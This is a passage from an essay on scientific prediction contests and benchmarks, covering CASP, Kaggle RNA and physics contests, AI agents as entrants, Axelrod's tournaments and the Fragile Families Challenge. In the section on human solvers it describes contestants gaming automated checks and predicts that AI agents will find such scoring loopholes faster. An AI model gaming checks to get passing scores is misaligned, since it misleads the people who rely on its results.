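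CASP's organisers added RNA in 2022, hoping that the methods that had worked for proteins would carry over. The contest was much the same, and deep learning was by then well established. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) report that in 2024 the best deep learning entries were still no better than traditional ones, and that almost all predictions were poor when no similar structure was known. They think the main reason is that the archive holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, although RNA may also be inherently harder. So a well-designed blind test doesn't make up for missing data.

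CASP helped most clearly by making DeepMind's result believable. AlQuraishi thinks the success would have been much less convincing outside CASP, which is plausible because a company could otherwise have chosen its own test proteins. Earlier rounds had also shown everyone which methods worked, so DeepMind's team could start with the most promising one.

But the contest also tended to make groups guard their ideas until the results came out, so the field shared its best work only once every two years. AlQuraishi believes that Xu's distances and the folding software of another leading academic, Yang Zhang, might together have rivalled the first AlphaFold. Nobody had combined them because the two groups worked separately and largely in secret. In machine learning, where researchers share results every few months, someone would probably have tried it sooner. AlQuraishi wanted to keep CASP as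 the gold standard and add faster public tests between rounds.

### Keeping the test hard, and paying for it

A benchmark stops distinguishing good methods from better ones once a program gets nearly everything right. By 2024, predictions for single proteins had stopped improving, probably because they already matched the experimental structures about as closely as experimental error allowed. Most entrants, including nearly all the successful ones, were using some version of AlphaFold.

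The organisers responded by changing the questions. In its call for targets for the 2026 round, CASP asked experimenters for structures that AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 model, gets wrong: "If it struggles, we want it." The list included antibodies attached to their targets, drug-like molecules bound to proteins, RNA with no known relatives, and molecules that switch between several shapes. Better predictions in these areas would be useful, for instance in designing drugs.

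Choosing targets this way makes the scores harder to interpret. If organisers pick structures because one model fails on them, that model will look worse against its rivals than it would on an ordinary sample. Average scores may also fall from one round to the next even as methods improve. Organisers who do this should keep some ordinary targets in the test, or at least a fixed set of older ones, to show whether methods are improving.

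The organisers acknowledge that it also makes experimenters harder to recruit, since fewer structures qualify. CASP has needed about 1,300 targets over sixteen rounds, and the 101 used in 2024 came from 56 experimental groups. Each group has to keep its result out of papers, preprints and conferences until the modelling is over, which is a real sacrifice for anyone worried that another group will publish first. In return, the organisers invite experimenters to co-author papers in the journal issue devoted to the contest, where they discuss their own structures and judge how well the models captured them. Experimenters sometimes get scientific help as well. In 2024 an assessor used the comparison with predicted models to suggest possible improvements to three of the experimental structures.

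The 2026 round ended with a meeting in Rome in November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, write that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their answers. The news came from the supercomputing centre itself and consists of rankings. A team can rank first on immune complexes while getting most of them wrong, so the rankings don't show whether anyone has solved the harder problems the organisers asked for.

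Even a benchmark that contributed to a Nobel Prize can lose its funding. The US National Institute of General Medical Sciences supported the work on CASP's 2024 round. In 2025 CASP lost its US government funding, and DeepMind made a stopgap gift to keep it going. The footer of CASP's website still named the institute as its sponsor in 2026, but that doesn't establish that the grant had resumed.

The gift left the contest partly dependent on a company whose models it tests. Blind scoring limits how much a donor could influence any single result, but a donor could still influence which categories survive. The 2026 call for targets shows no sign of favouritism, since the organisers asked for exactly the structures that DeepMind's model gets wrong. Still, if a benchmark's most important outsiders take decades to arrive, it needs a funder willing to wait that long. D3R, a series of tests on how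 drug molecules bind to proteins, ran for some years and is no longer active.

### Inviting everyone to try RNA

After the disappointing RNA results of 2024, a group led by Rhiju Das's laboratory at Stanford decided to look beyond specialists and, in February 2025, launched a contest on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where anyone can enter machine learning competitions. According to NVIDIA, the chip company, the prize money was $75,000, split among the top three teams. More than 1,700 teams took part, according to *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2025).

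The hosts did much of the preparatory work that would have stopped a newcomer. They supplied a cleaned set of known RNA structures for training, a practice test made from an earlier CASP, and tables comparing each sequence with related ones. Entrants had to predict the position of only one atom in each nucleotide, the unit of an RNA chain, and the scoring program allowed for mistakes in how they numbered the nucleotides. All this would have helped a predictor like the one that had trouble with CASP's software in 2018. The leaderboard also showed entrants the scores to beat, which were those of AlphaFold 3 and of Vfold, the human expert team that had led the RNA category at CASP in 2024.

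Entrants submitted programs instead of predictions. Kaggle ran each program on hidden sequences with no internet access, which kept the test secret and prevented anyone from adjusting an answer by hand. The score compares each nucleotide's predicted position with its true one:

score = (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

Here L is the length of the real structure, dᵢ is the error in the position of nucleotide i when the predicted and real structures are overlaid as closely as possible, and d₀ is a distance that grows with L. A nucleotide in exactly the right place counts as 1, and one that is off by d₀ counts as a half. For an RNA of 100 nucleotides, d₀ is about 3.5 ångströms. A score above 0.45 means the overall fold is right. Each program could make five attempts at a structure, and only the best counted.

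The contest used 43 unreleased structures. Teams developed their programs against 23 of them between February and May, while a public leaderboard showed their current average score on most of the 23. Three weeks in, the team d4t4 scored higher than both AlphaFold 3 and Vfold and published its training code, which others built on. Because repeated feedback lets people tune a program to a particular test, the hosts based the final ranking on the other 20 structures, which became available only after entries had closed. Human experts had also tried ten of those 20 in a parallel blind test called RNA-Puzzles.

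| | All 20 structures | The 10 also given to human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Vfold (human experts) | not available | 0.507 |
| john | 0.578 | 0.491 |
| odat | 0.562 | 0.418 |
| Eigen | 0.543 | 0.425 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 0.464 | 0.396 |
| Closest structure already in the archive | 0.679 | 0.611 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the top three were within statistical error of Vfold. That is true, but ten structures are enough to detect only a large difference, and two of the three were more than 0.08 behind Vfold. The lead over AlphaFold 3 on all 20 structures is better supported.

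The winning strategy, surprisingly, was to search the archive for a known structure that resembled the target and use it as a template, without deep learning. Specialists knew this approach well, but recent deep learning programs for RNA had largely dropped it. The program that john submitted did use deep learning for some targets, but it would have scored slightly higher without it. For one very large RNA, the newcomers' programs found a template that the experts had missed because their template library was out of date.

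The last row of the table shows how much depended on templates. It gives the score for submitting the most similar structure in the archive, which one could identify only by already knowing the answer, and no team's average came close. A potential template existed for 19 of the 20 targets, compared with 3 of 12 at CASP in 2022. CASP's organisers, some of whom co-wrote the Kaggle paper, say in their 2026 call for targets that deep learning is usually no better than classical methods on RNA, and that both fail badly without a similar known structure. In *RNA-Puzzles in the AI era*, Miao and Westhof recommend reporting results with and without templates separately, and checking whether a model's training data included something close to the answer. The Kaggle entrants became very good at finding and using templates, which is valuable, but the contest gives little evidence about whether they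 can predict a new kind of fold.

### Who the RNA winners were, and whether they stayed

Lee and colleagues write that the contest "recruited thousands of people". Under the stricter definition used here, it got thousands of people to enter.

The paper identifies the winners only by their Kaggle names, but many entrants evidently became co-authors, so the author list helps suggest who they were. Eigen shares its name with Eigen Bio, a New York company among the authors' affiliations, so that team may already have been working in biology. "Odat" appears to be Toshiyuki Oda, one of the authors. The Toyama CE Team, which had the fourth-best average, presumably came from the medical equipment centre of the University of Toyama Hospital. Other affiliations include a media informatics group in Chemnitz, two drug companies and an expressway technology firm in Chengdu. We can't tell from people's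 employers what they trained in, but they probably weren't all RNA specialists.

There are a few signs that contestants stayed in the field. After the contest, a member of d4t4 built a program that combined several teams' methods and scored 0.635 on the final 20 structures, above any single entry. The hosts combined some of the same ideas in their own model. The paper's first two authors, Shujun He and Youhan Lee, share a surname and initial with two authors of a 2022 paper on an earlier Kaggle contest, which involved the Stanford laboratory and was about how quickly RNA breaks down, though both names are common. Shujun He helped assess the RNA predictions at CASP in 2024, so if he competed in the earlier contest, he went from competitor to judge within about four years.

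The hosts have kept giving people reasons to return by running new contests. A 2023 contest, described in *Ribonanza* (2024), asked entrants to predict chemical measurements of RNA instead of its full shape, and drew about 800 teams. On 7 January 2026 the Das Lab launched a second contest on three-dimensional structure, with a deadline in March. The lab made the hidden test harder by adding folds not found in nature, RNA bound to proteins and small molecules, and assemblies of up to 6,000 nucleotides. By mid-May it had not announced a winner on its news page.

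The entry list for that contest would show more about recruitment than the winning score would. Kaggle accounts carry over between competitions, so the hosts could count how many of the 2025 entrants came back when the templates were harder to find.

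## Opening a contest to everyone: who wins and who stays

Entrants to the Kaggle RNA contest only had to submit a working program. People from other fields sometimes win contests like this, and the host field often adopts their methods. There is much less evidence that the winners stay in the field. AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out a task with little human help, can now enter too. They do well enough that organisers may wonder whether they still need human solvers.

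### Whether outsiders have an advantage

Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied InnoCentive, a company that posts research problems for other firms and pays a prize for a solution. The study covered 166 problems from 26 firms, whose own scientists had tried and failed to solve most of them. Of as many as 80,000 registered solvers, 14,659 opened at least one full problem statement and 993 submitted a solution. The firms accepted solutions to 49 problems, from 59 people.

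Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the 993 and got 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. Each person rated a problem they had attempted on a scale from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it). The average was 2.9, so most entrants had worked fairly close to their own field. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate who would submit a solution and which submissions would win, allowing for factors such as hours worked and experience with similar problems.

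The paper reports that each extra point of distance was associated with 3.3% higher odds of winning, but the model's coefficients fit a rise of 3.3 percentage points better. On that reading, someone who rated the problem a 7 for distance would be about 20 percentage points more likely to win than someone who rated it a 1. That would be a big advantage, but the estimate is shaky because its margin of error reaches down to about zero and the simple correlation between distance and winning was only 0.09. Women who submitted were also more likely to win, but only seven of the winners in the sample were women.

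The entrants chose their own problems, which limits what an organiser can conclude from the result. A biologist who opened a chemistry problem and had no idea how to start would have closed it and never received the survey. So the study compares outsiders who thought they had something to offer with insiders who thought the same. The firms' choice of problems probably favoured outsiders too, because the firms had already solved the ones their own specialists could. I think the study is decent evidence that methods from other fields can solve some stuck problems, but not that outsiders are better in general.

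The InnoCentive evidence doesn't show whether contests recruit people into a field, because InnoCentive kept firms and solvers anonymous to each other, and winners signed over the rights to their solutions and took the money. We have to look for signs that winners stayed in contests where the host field knew who the winners were.

### Mapping Dark Matter, 2011

Dark matter bends light, which slightly stretches our view of distant galaxies. Astronomers can map the dark matter by measuring the shapes of many galaxies very accurately. Kitching, Rhodes and colleagues (2012), in *Image Analysis for Cosmology*, describe a two-month Kaggle contest in which entrants measured the shapes of 60,000 simulated, blurred galaxies, after practising on 40,000 with known answers. For a galaxy with long axis a and short axis b, the size of the ellipticity is

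e = (a − b) / (a + b)

The score was the typical error in a galaxy's estimated ellipticity, which is 0 for a circle and 0.33 for a galaxy twice as long as it is wide. (Strictly, the error was in two components of ellipticity that also describe the galaxy's tilt.) SExtractor, the program astronomers use most widely for this measurement, had an error of 0.086, and the winners had an error of 0.015.

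Seventy-three teams entered, and most participants had no background in astronomy. The winners were David Kirkby, a particle physicist at the University of California, Irvine, and his student Daniel Margala. They fitted a model to each image and corrected the results with a neural network, using software already common in particle physics. Most of their accuracy came from the fit, but without the network they would have come about ninth. A specialist in verifying signatures and an analyst at Deloitte came third, and a glaciology student came fourth.

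Kitching and colleagues report a threefold improvement on published results, though their figures give a range of 1.7 to 3.8 times, depending on the earlier result. Jason Rhodes, an astrophysicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, expected the methods to contribute to software for the Euclid space telescope, according to Popular Science's *How a Team of Enthusiasts Are Mapping Dark Matter* (2011).

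The contest probably sped up a move into the field that Kirkby had already begun. Symmetry's *A brainy look at dark matter* says he was already connecting his collider work with two large sky surveys, and he called the contest an "ideal opportunity" for someone breaking into a new field. Several other entrants, including the glaciologist, co-wrote the 2012 results paper. This gave them a publication in the host field, but it mostly shows that they wrote up their entries.

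### The Merck contest, 2012

The drug company Merck asked entrants to predict how strongly molecules would act on 15 biological targets. *Merck achieves 17% predictive improvement in drug discovery with Kaggle*, a promotional case study, reports a prize of $40,000. Merck had already described each molecule as a list of numbers, so a team could compete without knowing any chemistry.

George Dahl, a graduate student in machine learning at the University of Toronto, led the winning team, which adapted a neural network from speech recognition. The team's approach included training one network on several targets at once. The targets share the network's inner layers, so measurements for one help it predict another, which is useful when each target has little data. *Multi-task Neural Networks for QSAR Predictions* (Dahl, Jaitly and Salakhutdinov, 2014) reports a gain of about 15% over Merck's own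 baseline.

Some drug researchers were sceptical, as *Massively Multitask Networks for Drug Discovery* (2015) records, but the method caught on. In 2015 Merck published a study of a larger set of its data. According to the summary in *Deep Learning for Computational Chemistry* (2017), the study found that deep networks beat the field's usual method in most cases and were practical to use. Researchers at another drug company, Vertex, tried the networks on their own data, and in *Modeling Industrial ADMET Data with Multitask Networks* (2016) they credit the contest with having "catalyzed a surge of interest".

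Of the three cases, this one gives the best evidence of recruitment. Well over a year after the contest, Dahl and colleagues published new work on 19 public datasets, and they write that the winning team's use of neural networks inspired it. That links their paper to the contest, but it doesn't show that they would have stayed out of drug research otherwise. The evidence also covers less than two years and only one research group.

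### The Higgs contest, 2014

ATLAS, one of the big experiments at the particle physics laboratory CERN, gave entrants simulated particle collisions and asked them to pick out those that had produced a Higgs boson. According to the organisers' HiggsML website, 1,785 teams sent in 35,772 entries over four months, a record for Kaggle at the time. The score estimated how convincing a discovery would be:

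AMS = √( 2 [ (s + b + 10) ln(1 + s/(b + 10)) − s ] )

Here s is the expected number of real Higgs events among those a program selects, and b is the expected number of false ones. A program that selected 100 real events and 1,000 false ones would score about 3.1. The score is roughly s/√b, so a program does well by selecting only the events most likely to be real.

Gábor Melis, who had studied software engineering and mathematics, won with a score of 3.81. ATLAS's *Machine Learning Wins the Higgs Challenge* (2014) describes his entry as a set of neural networks with "no physics knowledge". But physicists had put some of that knowledge into the data, which included quantities they had designed to separate real events from false ones.

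The most useful entry for physics, by Tianqi Chen, a doctoral student in machine learning, and Tong He, a master's student, came 45th. Early in the contest they had released a program called XGBoost, which many other teams used. It was a fast version of a method physicists had used for years, which must have made it easier to adopt. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020) report in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* that its use in particle physics was still growing.

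The organisers tried hard to draw the winners into particle physics. They held a workshop, published its proceedings, gave Chen and He a special award and brought them and Melis to CERN. But Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin's account of what followed covers the reuse of the data and software, and gives no sign that the winners took up physics. I can't see good evidence that the contest recruited anyone to the field, although the field clearly borrowed a method from it.

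A publication can mislead someone counting the people a contest has brought into a field, because a successful contestant may be committed to contests rather than to any of the sciences that host them. For example, the runner-up, Tim Salimans, was an econometrician who had won a 2012 Kaggle contest on locating dark matter and co-written the astronomy paper about it (Harvey, Kitching and colleagues (2013), *Observing Dark Worlds*). Two years after that contest, he was sorting particle collisions, and he told ATLAS that such competitions were a good way to try out new techniques and update skills.

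### What it costs to enter

Astronomers had run several contests on galaxy shapes before 2011, and Kitching and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison:

| Contest | Open to | Simulated galaxies | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP1 | Specialists | 0.7 million | 14 |
| STEP2 | Specialists | 2 million | 16 |
| GREAT08 | Anyone | 30 million | 9 |
| GREAT10 | Anyone | 50 million | 9 |
| Mapping Dark Matter | Anyone | 0.1 million | 73 |

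Opening the contest to everyone did not by itself increase the number of teams. It did change who entered, since two of the nine GREAT08 teams were made up of computer scientists, and one of those two teams won. For the 2011 contest, the organisers also banned jargon, made the data small enough to download over a modem, provided training examples and chose a score that a non-specialist could understand. They moved the contest to Kaggle at the same time, so we can't tell which change mattered most.

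There is some direct testimony that specialist vocabulary is a barrier. Kirkby told Popular Science that new fields are hard to enter because "there's so much jargon", and that the contest had put the question in a way that was easy to understand. Someone put off by the jargon would be a better witness than Kirkby, who did well, but such people are rarely interviewed.

TrackML, a later particle physics contest, is the most striking example of how long it can take to get a first score. Entrants had to join about 100,000 measured points into some 10,000 particle tracks. In the first phase, on Kaggle in 2018, they uploaded a file of answers, and 656 people took part. In the second phase they uploaded software, which the organisers timed, and only seven got a score above zero, even after a five-month extension.

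Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin list several likely reasons. The second phase ran on a less popular site where people couldn't earn Kaggle points. Entrants had to write in C++, which fewer of them knew, and couldn't see the error logs. A program scored zero unless it was more than 50% accurate and took less than ten minutes per collision. Having to submit a program probably wasn't the main obstacle. Between 2016 and 2024, Kaggle's program contests rose from 0 to 24 a year while its file contests fell from 26 to 3 (Yao 2026, *Stranded Credentials*), and the RNA contest, which required programs, drew over 1,700 teams.

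The seven did excellent work, and their best programs were roughly ten times faster than physicists' existing ones, though on simplified data. Machine learning wasn't central to any of the top three programs, and the leaders had mostly improved on physicists' own tracking methods. A contest that is hard to enter may therefore suit an organiser who wants a solution, but it is a bad way to bring in a new discipline.

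TrackML also suggests that starter code helps people begin, but that many of them then improve little on its score. The organisers supplied a few lines that scored about 22%, and a large group of entrants soon had scores between 20% and 25%. About a month in, some participants posted programs that scored over 50%, and a second group formed just above that level. One entrant, however, refined the organisers' simple method enough to finish ninth.

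Newcomers can use a baseline to see whether they have achieved anything the field would care about. In the 2012 dark matter contest, Harvey and colleagues scaled the score so that astronomers' standard program got about 1, and 143 of the 357 entrants beat it. I'd guess that having a baseline encourages people to continue, but nobody ran the contest without one to check. Keeping computing demands low may also help newcomers, but the evidence for that is no better. Harvey and colleagues limited their test to 120 galaxy clusters partly so that slow methods could compete, since the standard program took half an hour on each.

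Lack of access to data can exclude outsiders completely. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin explain that particle physicists traditionally share their results but not their data. ATLAS got around this by using simulated collisions, and later released all 818,238 of them publicly. People have since used them in courses, doctoral theses and papers. But the release left no hidden test set, and some later users got impressive scores by training on a column that nearly reveals the answer.

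Most people who look at an open contest drop out before they get a score. On InnoCentive, an average of 241 people opened each problem and 10 submitted a solution. A 2025 data science contest described in the *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) had more than 400 registrations, and 80 people made a successful submission. An organiser with limited time should probably start by asking the people who dropped out what stopped them.

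### AI agents as entrants

Researchers usually test agents on old Kaggle contests and work out where each would have placed among the human teams. *DSGym* (2026) sets the threshold for a bronze medal at the top 10% in contests with over 1,000 teams. Under the same thresholds, gold in a contest the size of the Higgs one would require finishing in about the top 13.

*EurekAgent* (2026) reports an agent that won medals in six of seven past contests, five of them gold, and beat the median human team in all seven. It had one graphics processor and one day per contest. *AgentGA* (2026) describes another agent that beat 71% of human entrants on average across 16 contests. People have often published winning solutions to old contests, and a model may have seen them in training, so these results could overstate the agents' ability. But stronger models have come out since, so current agents may do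 better.

Agents predict protein structures less accurately when there is little to look up. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 agents on the proteins from CASP's 2024 round. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 on CASP's 100-point scale when it could search databases of known sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't, about the same as a random model. Even with the databases, agents scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3 on proteins with no similar known structure. But the rules barred them from using other neural networks, and in a real contest an agent could run AlphaFold.

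### What is left for human solvers

AI agents can enter any contest that a program can score, so an organiser who only wants a better score can pay for computing instead of advertising for people. Kirkby spent a summer on an unfamiliar problem and came first, but a newcomer who tried that today might finish behind dozens of agents, and would have less reason to think the field needed them.

More of the work left for people is in the other three roles: defining the task, writing the items and judging the answers. A 2015 contest on particle decays, which Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin also describe, shows why. The organisers had turned physicists' usual sanity checks into automatic tests, but the top teams got round them and earned perfect scores with solutions that made no physical sense. Physicists then had to check the top 20 entries by hand, and gave a separate prize to two people whose methods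 were sound. Agents will presumably find such loopholes faster than people, so the field will need more people who can recognise a meaningless answer.

Human solvers may still matter. Kaggle allows AI help, yet Yao finds that medals from the previous year predicted people's performance nearly as well after ChatGPT arrived as before. This suggests that the person still made a difference, although some medalists may just have had better tools or more computing power. Yao's data also stop in 2025, before the agents described above.

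Another reason is variety. Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute the outsider advantage to people from different fields seeing a problem differently, and a thousand agents built on the same few models may not have that range of views. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) sets out a way to test this by measuring how far agents' solutions differ from those in people's public notebooks for ten Kaggle contests.

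I find a third argument more convincing, that people learn enough to do the other jobs by solving problems themselves. The GREAT08 organisers had given every galaxy in an image the same distortion, and the best entries exploited this by averaging all the galaxies together, which wouldn't work on a real sky. Someone who has spent a month on such a problem knows where its score can mislead, and is much better prepared to design the next test. An organiser who wants recruits should therefore keep a place for human solvers even when agents score better, much as a teacher still sets problems that a computer can do.

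That only works if the newcomers solve enough of the problem themselves. An agent could have written the C++ that kept people out of TrackML, leaving a glaciologist free to think about particle tracks. But it could also have produced the whole entry while the glaciologist learned nothing about particle physics. The leaderboard would look the same in both cases, so organisers will have to check whether entrants can explain their methods.

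## Drawing social scientists in: game tournaments and prediction contests

Social scientists have run contests of their own. A political scientist's tournament on cooperation attracted game theorists, computer hobbyists and a few natural scientists. Sociologists later invited data scientists to predict how people's lives would turn out, and psychologists have tested their theories of how people make choices against machine learning. All of these contests influenced the fields that ran them, but there is less evidence that the newcomers stayed.

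### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, invited experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, to send him computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and score as follows:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
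|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 points each | You get 0, the other gets 5 |
| You defect | You get 5, the other gets 0 | 1 point each |

Whatever the other player does, you score more by defecting (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). But if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. Cooperation can be the better choice if the same two players meet repeatedly, because each can respond to what the other did before. Axelrod (1980) called his report on the tournament a "primer" on playing this repeated version well.

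Axelrod (1984), *The Evolution of Cooperation*, lists fourteen entries: four by economists, three by psychologists, two by mathematicians, one by a mathematician and a psychologist together, one by a political scientist, one by a sociologist, and two with no discipline given. Every program played games of 200 moves against each of the others, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit for Tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the shortest program and had the highest average score. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move.

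For the second tournament, Axelrod advertised in magazines for users of small computers, invited the earlier entrants back and gave everyone a detailed analysis of the first results. He received 62 entries from six countries, including one from a ten-year-old. Rapoport resubmitted Tit for Tat, which won again.

Tester, an entry in the second tournament, defects on its first move to test its opponent's response. If the opponent retaliates, Tester cooperates and then plays Tit for Tat. If not, it cooperates twice and then defects on every other move. Tit for Two Tats, a more forgiving program than Tit for Tat, retaliates only after two defections in a row, so Tester can exploit it indefinitely.

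| Move | Tit for Tat v. Tester | Points | Tit for Two Tats v. Tester | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate, defect | 0–5 | cooperate, defect | 0–5 |
| 2 | defect, cooperate | 5–0 | cooperate, cooperate | 3–3 |
| 3 | cooperate, cooperate | 3–3 | cooperate, cooperate | 3–3 |
| 4 | cooperate, cooperate | 3–3 | cooperate, defect | 0–5 |
| 5 | cooperate, cooperate | 3–3 | cooperate, cooperate | 3–3 |
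| 6 | cooperate, cooperate | 3–3 | cooperate, defect | 0–5 |
| Total | | 17–17 | | 9–24 |

Tit for Tat never outscores its opponent in a match, but it won Axelrod's tournaments because it settled into cooperation with almost everyone. Tit for Two Tats would have won the first tournament, but came only 24th in the second, where it met programs like Tester. Each entrant therefore supplied part of the test that the others faced, as well as a solution to it.

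The entry lists give only weak evidence of recruitment. Of the 13 first-round entries with named authors, nine had an author who entered again, but those authors were already specialists. Most of the newcomers in the second round were hobbyists, and there was no third round to show whether they would return. Only 12 of the 62 second-round entries list an academic discipline, and three of those come from disciplines missing from the first round: physics, computer science and biology. The biologist, John Maynard Smith, had already been applying game theory to animal behaviour for years.

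### How the game reached biology

The tournament influenced biology mostly through Axelrod's later collaboration with the biologist William Hamilton, whom he approached after realising that his results might apply to evolution. Their 1981 paper in *Science* won the journal's main prize.

In biology, the question becomes whether a strategy, once common, can keep out rivals. Successful strategies leave more copies, so no animal has to plan ahead. Let w be the chance, after each move, that two players will meet again. Two players using Tit for Tat can each expect a total of 3/(1 − w) points. A player who always defects against Tit for Tat gets 5 points once and 1 point per move afterwards, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). One who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − w²). If w is 0.9, these totals are 30, 14 and about 26, so neither rival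 can spread. Axelrod proved that if these two can't invade a population playing Tit for Tat, no other strategy can. With these payoffs, that holds whenever w is at least 2/3.

A population that always defects is also stable against a single newcomer, which raises the question of how cooperation could begin. Axelrod's answer was that cooperators could arrive in a cluster. With w at 0.9, a player using Tit for Tat gets 30 points with its own kind and 9 with a defector, while defectors get 10 from each other. If p is the share of its meetings that are with its own kind, Tit for Tat does better when

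30p + 9(1 − p) > 10

which is true once p is above 1/21, or about 5%.

Neither calculation requires a tournament. The tournament contributed a simple strategy that had done well against dozens of others, and it gave a political scientist a reason to talk to a biologist. Hamilton had worked on the evolution of cooperation since the 1960s, but the tournament may well have brought him to this game. A large literature followed. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) quotes a 2012 review that found nearly 15,000 papers on the prisoner's dilemma from the previous two years. The figure comes from a Google Scholar search, so it presumably includes many papers that only mention the game.

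### Whether the tournament narrowed the field

Some game theorists think this attention did harm, because it led people to treat one strategy in one game as a general account of cooperation. In a review of Axelrod's sequel, *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Ken Binmore points out that game theorists had known since the early 1950s that cooperation can last in a repeated game. Their result, the folk theorem, describes all the outcomes players can sustain if they expect to keep meeting, and there are infinitely many. He thinks Axelrod ran complicated simulations to find things theorists could often have worked out directly.

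Binmore also doubts that Tit for Tat did especially well. Axelrod had simulated evolution by letting the higher-scoring programs make up more of the population in each generation, and Tit for Tat ended up the most common. But when Bruce Linster repeated the simulation, Tit for Tat made up only a little over a sixth of the survivors. When Linster varied the programs' starting shares, it ended up the most common only about a quarter of the time. When he replaced Axelrod's entries with the 26 simplest possible strategies, more than half of the final population usually played Grim, which responds to a single defection by defecting forever.

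The tournament's result depended on its rules as well as its entrants. Rapoport and colleagues used the scores from the first tournament to test a different format, in which the 15 programs were divided into three groups of five and the group winners went on to a final. Across all 756,756 ways of dividing them, Tit for Tat won 11% of the time, and the program that had originally come second won 30%. (Amnon Rapoport, no relation to Tit for Tat's author as far as the paper indicates, had co-written the entry that originally came sixth, which won 25%.) They also ranked the programs by how many opponents each had beaten, which put Tit for Tat last. That comparison is less persuasive, because counting wins treats a game in which both players can gain as purely competitive.

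A different challenge came in 2012 from William Press, a computational biologist who had trained as an astrophysicist, and the physicist Freeman Dyson. They proved that a player who remembers only the previous move can force a fixed relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the opponent does. One version is extortion:

(my score − 1) = 3 × (your score − 1)

The 1 is what each player gets when both defect, and the extortioner chooses the 3. An opponent facing this strategy does best by always cooperating, but then averages about 1.9 points a move while the extortioner averages 3.7. Researchers had studied the game for some sixty years, and run tournaments for thirty, without noticing this. Their oversight supports Binmore's complaint that they had relied too much on simulation. The discovery also shows that the game was still attracting scientists from other fields long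 after Axelrod had stopped advertising for entrants.

But extortion is a poor way to win a tournament. When two extortioners meet, they can satisfy both their equations only if each gets 1 point a move. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) added strategies to Axelrod's field, including several of Press and Dyson's type, which ended up scattered through the ranking. A generous variant came first and Tit for Tat fourth.

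Knight and colleagues recovered the original programs and ran the second tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen, which had placed third in Axelrod's report, won 31%. The result was therefore fairly robust for that set of entrants, but when each move had a 1% chance of error, Tit for Tat fell below tenth place. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points per move instead of 3 until another error occurs. In a noise-free tournament of 272 strategies, most of the leaders were programs that researchers had trained by computer. The best of the original entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place.

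Axelrod had anticipated some of this. His 1984 book lists three programs that would have won the first tournament, including the sample he had sent contestants to show the format, and it proves that when the future matters enough, no strategy is best against all opponents. He also recalculated the second tournament six times, each time giving one type of opponent five times its original weight, and Tit for Tat won five of the six. This is a good answer to the charge that he got lucky with the mix of entrants, but all six versions used the same 63 programs, so they couldn't show what would happen against strategies nobody had submitted. Despite his criticism, Binmore credits Axelrod with showing game theorists that evolution could help explain which of the folk theorem's many outcomes occur.

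The charge that researchers narrowed their attention to one strategy seems overstated. Popular writers often treated Tit for Tat as a law of nature, but specialists soon proposed rivals, and Knight and colleagues could draw on over 200 strategies that weren't in the original tournament. The charge that researchers narrowed their attention to one game is stronger. Rapoport and colleagues know of only one later tournament of this kind that changed Axelrod's payoffs, although in earlier experiments with people the rate of cooperation had ranged from 27% to 77% depending on the payoffs. Still, the prisoner's dilemma was already popular before 1979, so showing that the tournament crowded out other games would require counting how many researchers worked on them before and after it.

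### Predicting how lives turn out

In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, sociologists supplied the problem and invited data scientists to help solve it. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Entrants received almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted or had trouble affording basic needs, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

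Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported the results in 2020. They scored predictions by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the training average)

so a perfect model would get 1 and a useless one 0. Of the 160 teams' models, the best reached about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and only about 0.05 for the other outcomes. The organisers compared them with a simple regression using four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age nine. The best machine learning entries were only a little better than that.

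The result disappointed the data scientists, but sociologists learned something they couldn't easily have learned from their usual methods. Sivak, Pankowska and colleagues (2024) explain in *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* that social scientists normally test whether a factor is associated with an outcome in the data they already have. A factor can pass that test and still be of little use for predicting outcomes for people outside that data. Because so many teams failed with the same data, it was hard to blame one team's lack of skill. That left several possible explanations: the theories could be incomplete, the sample could be too small for machine learning, or much of what happens to a family could be chance.

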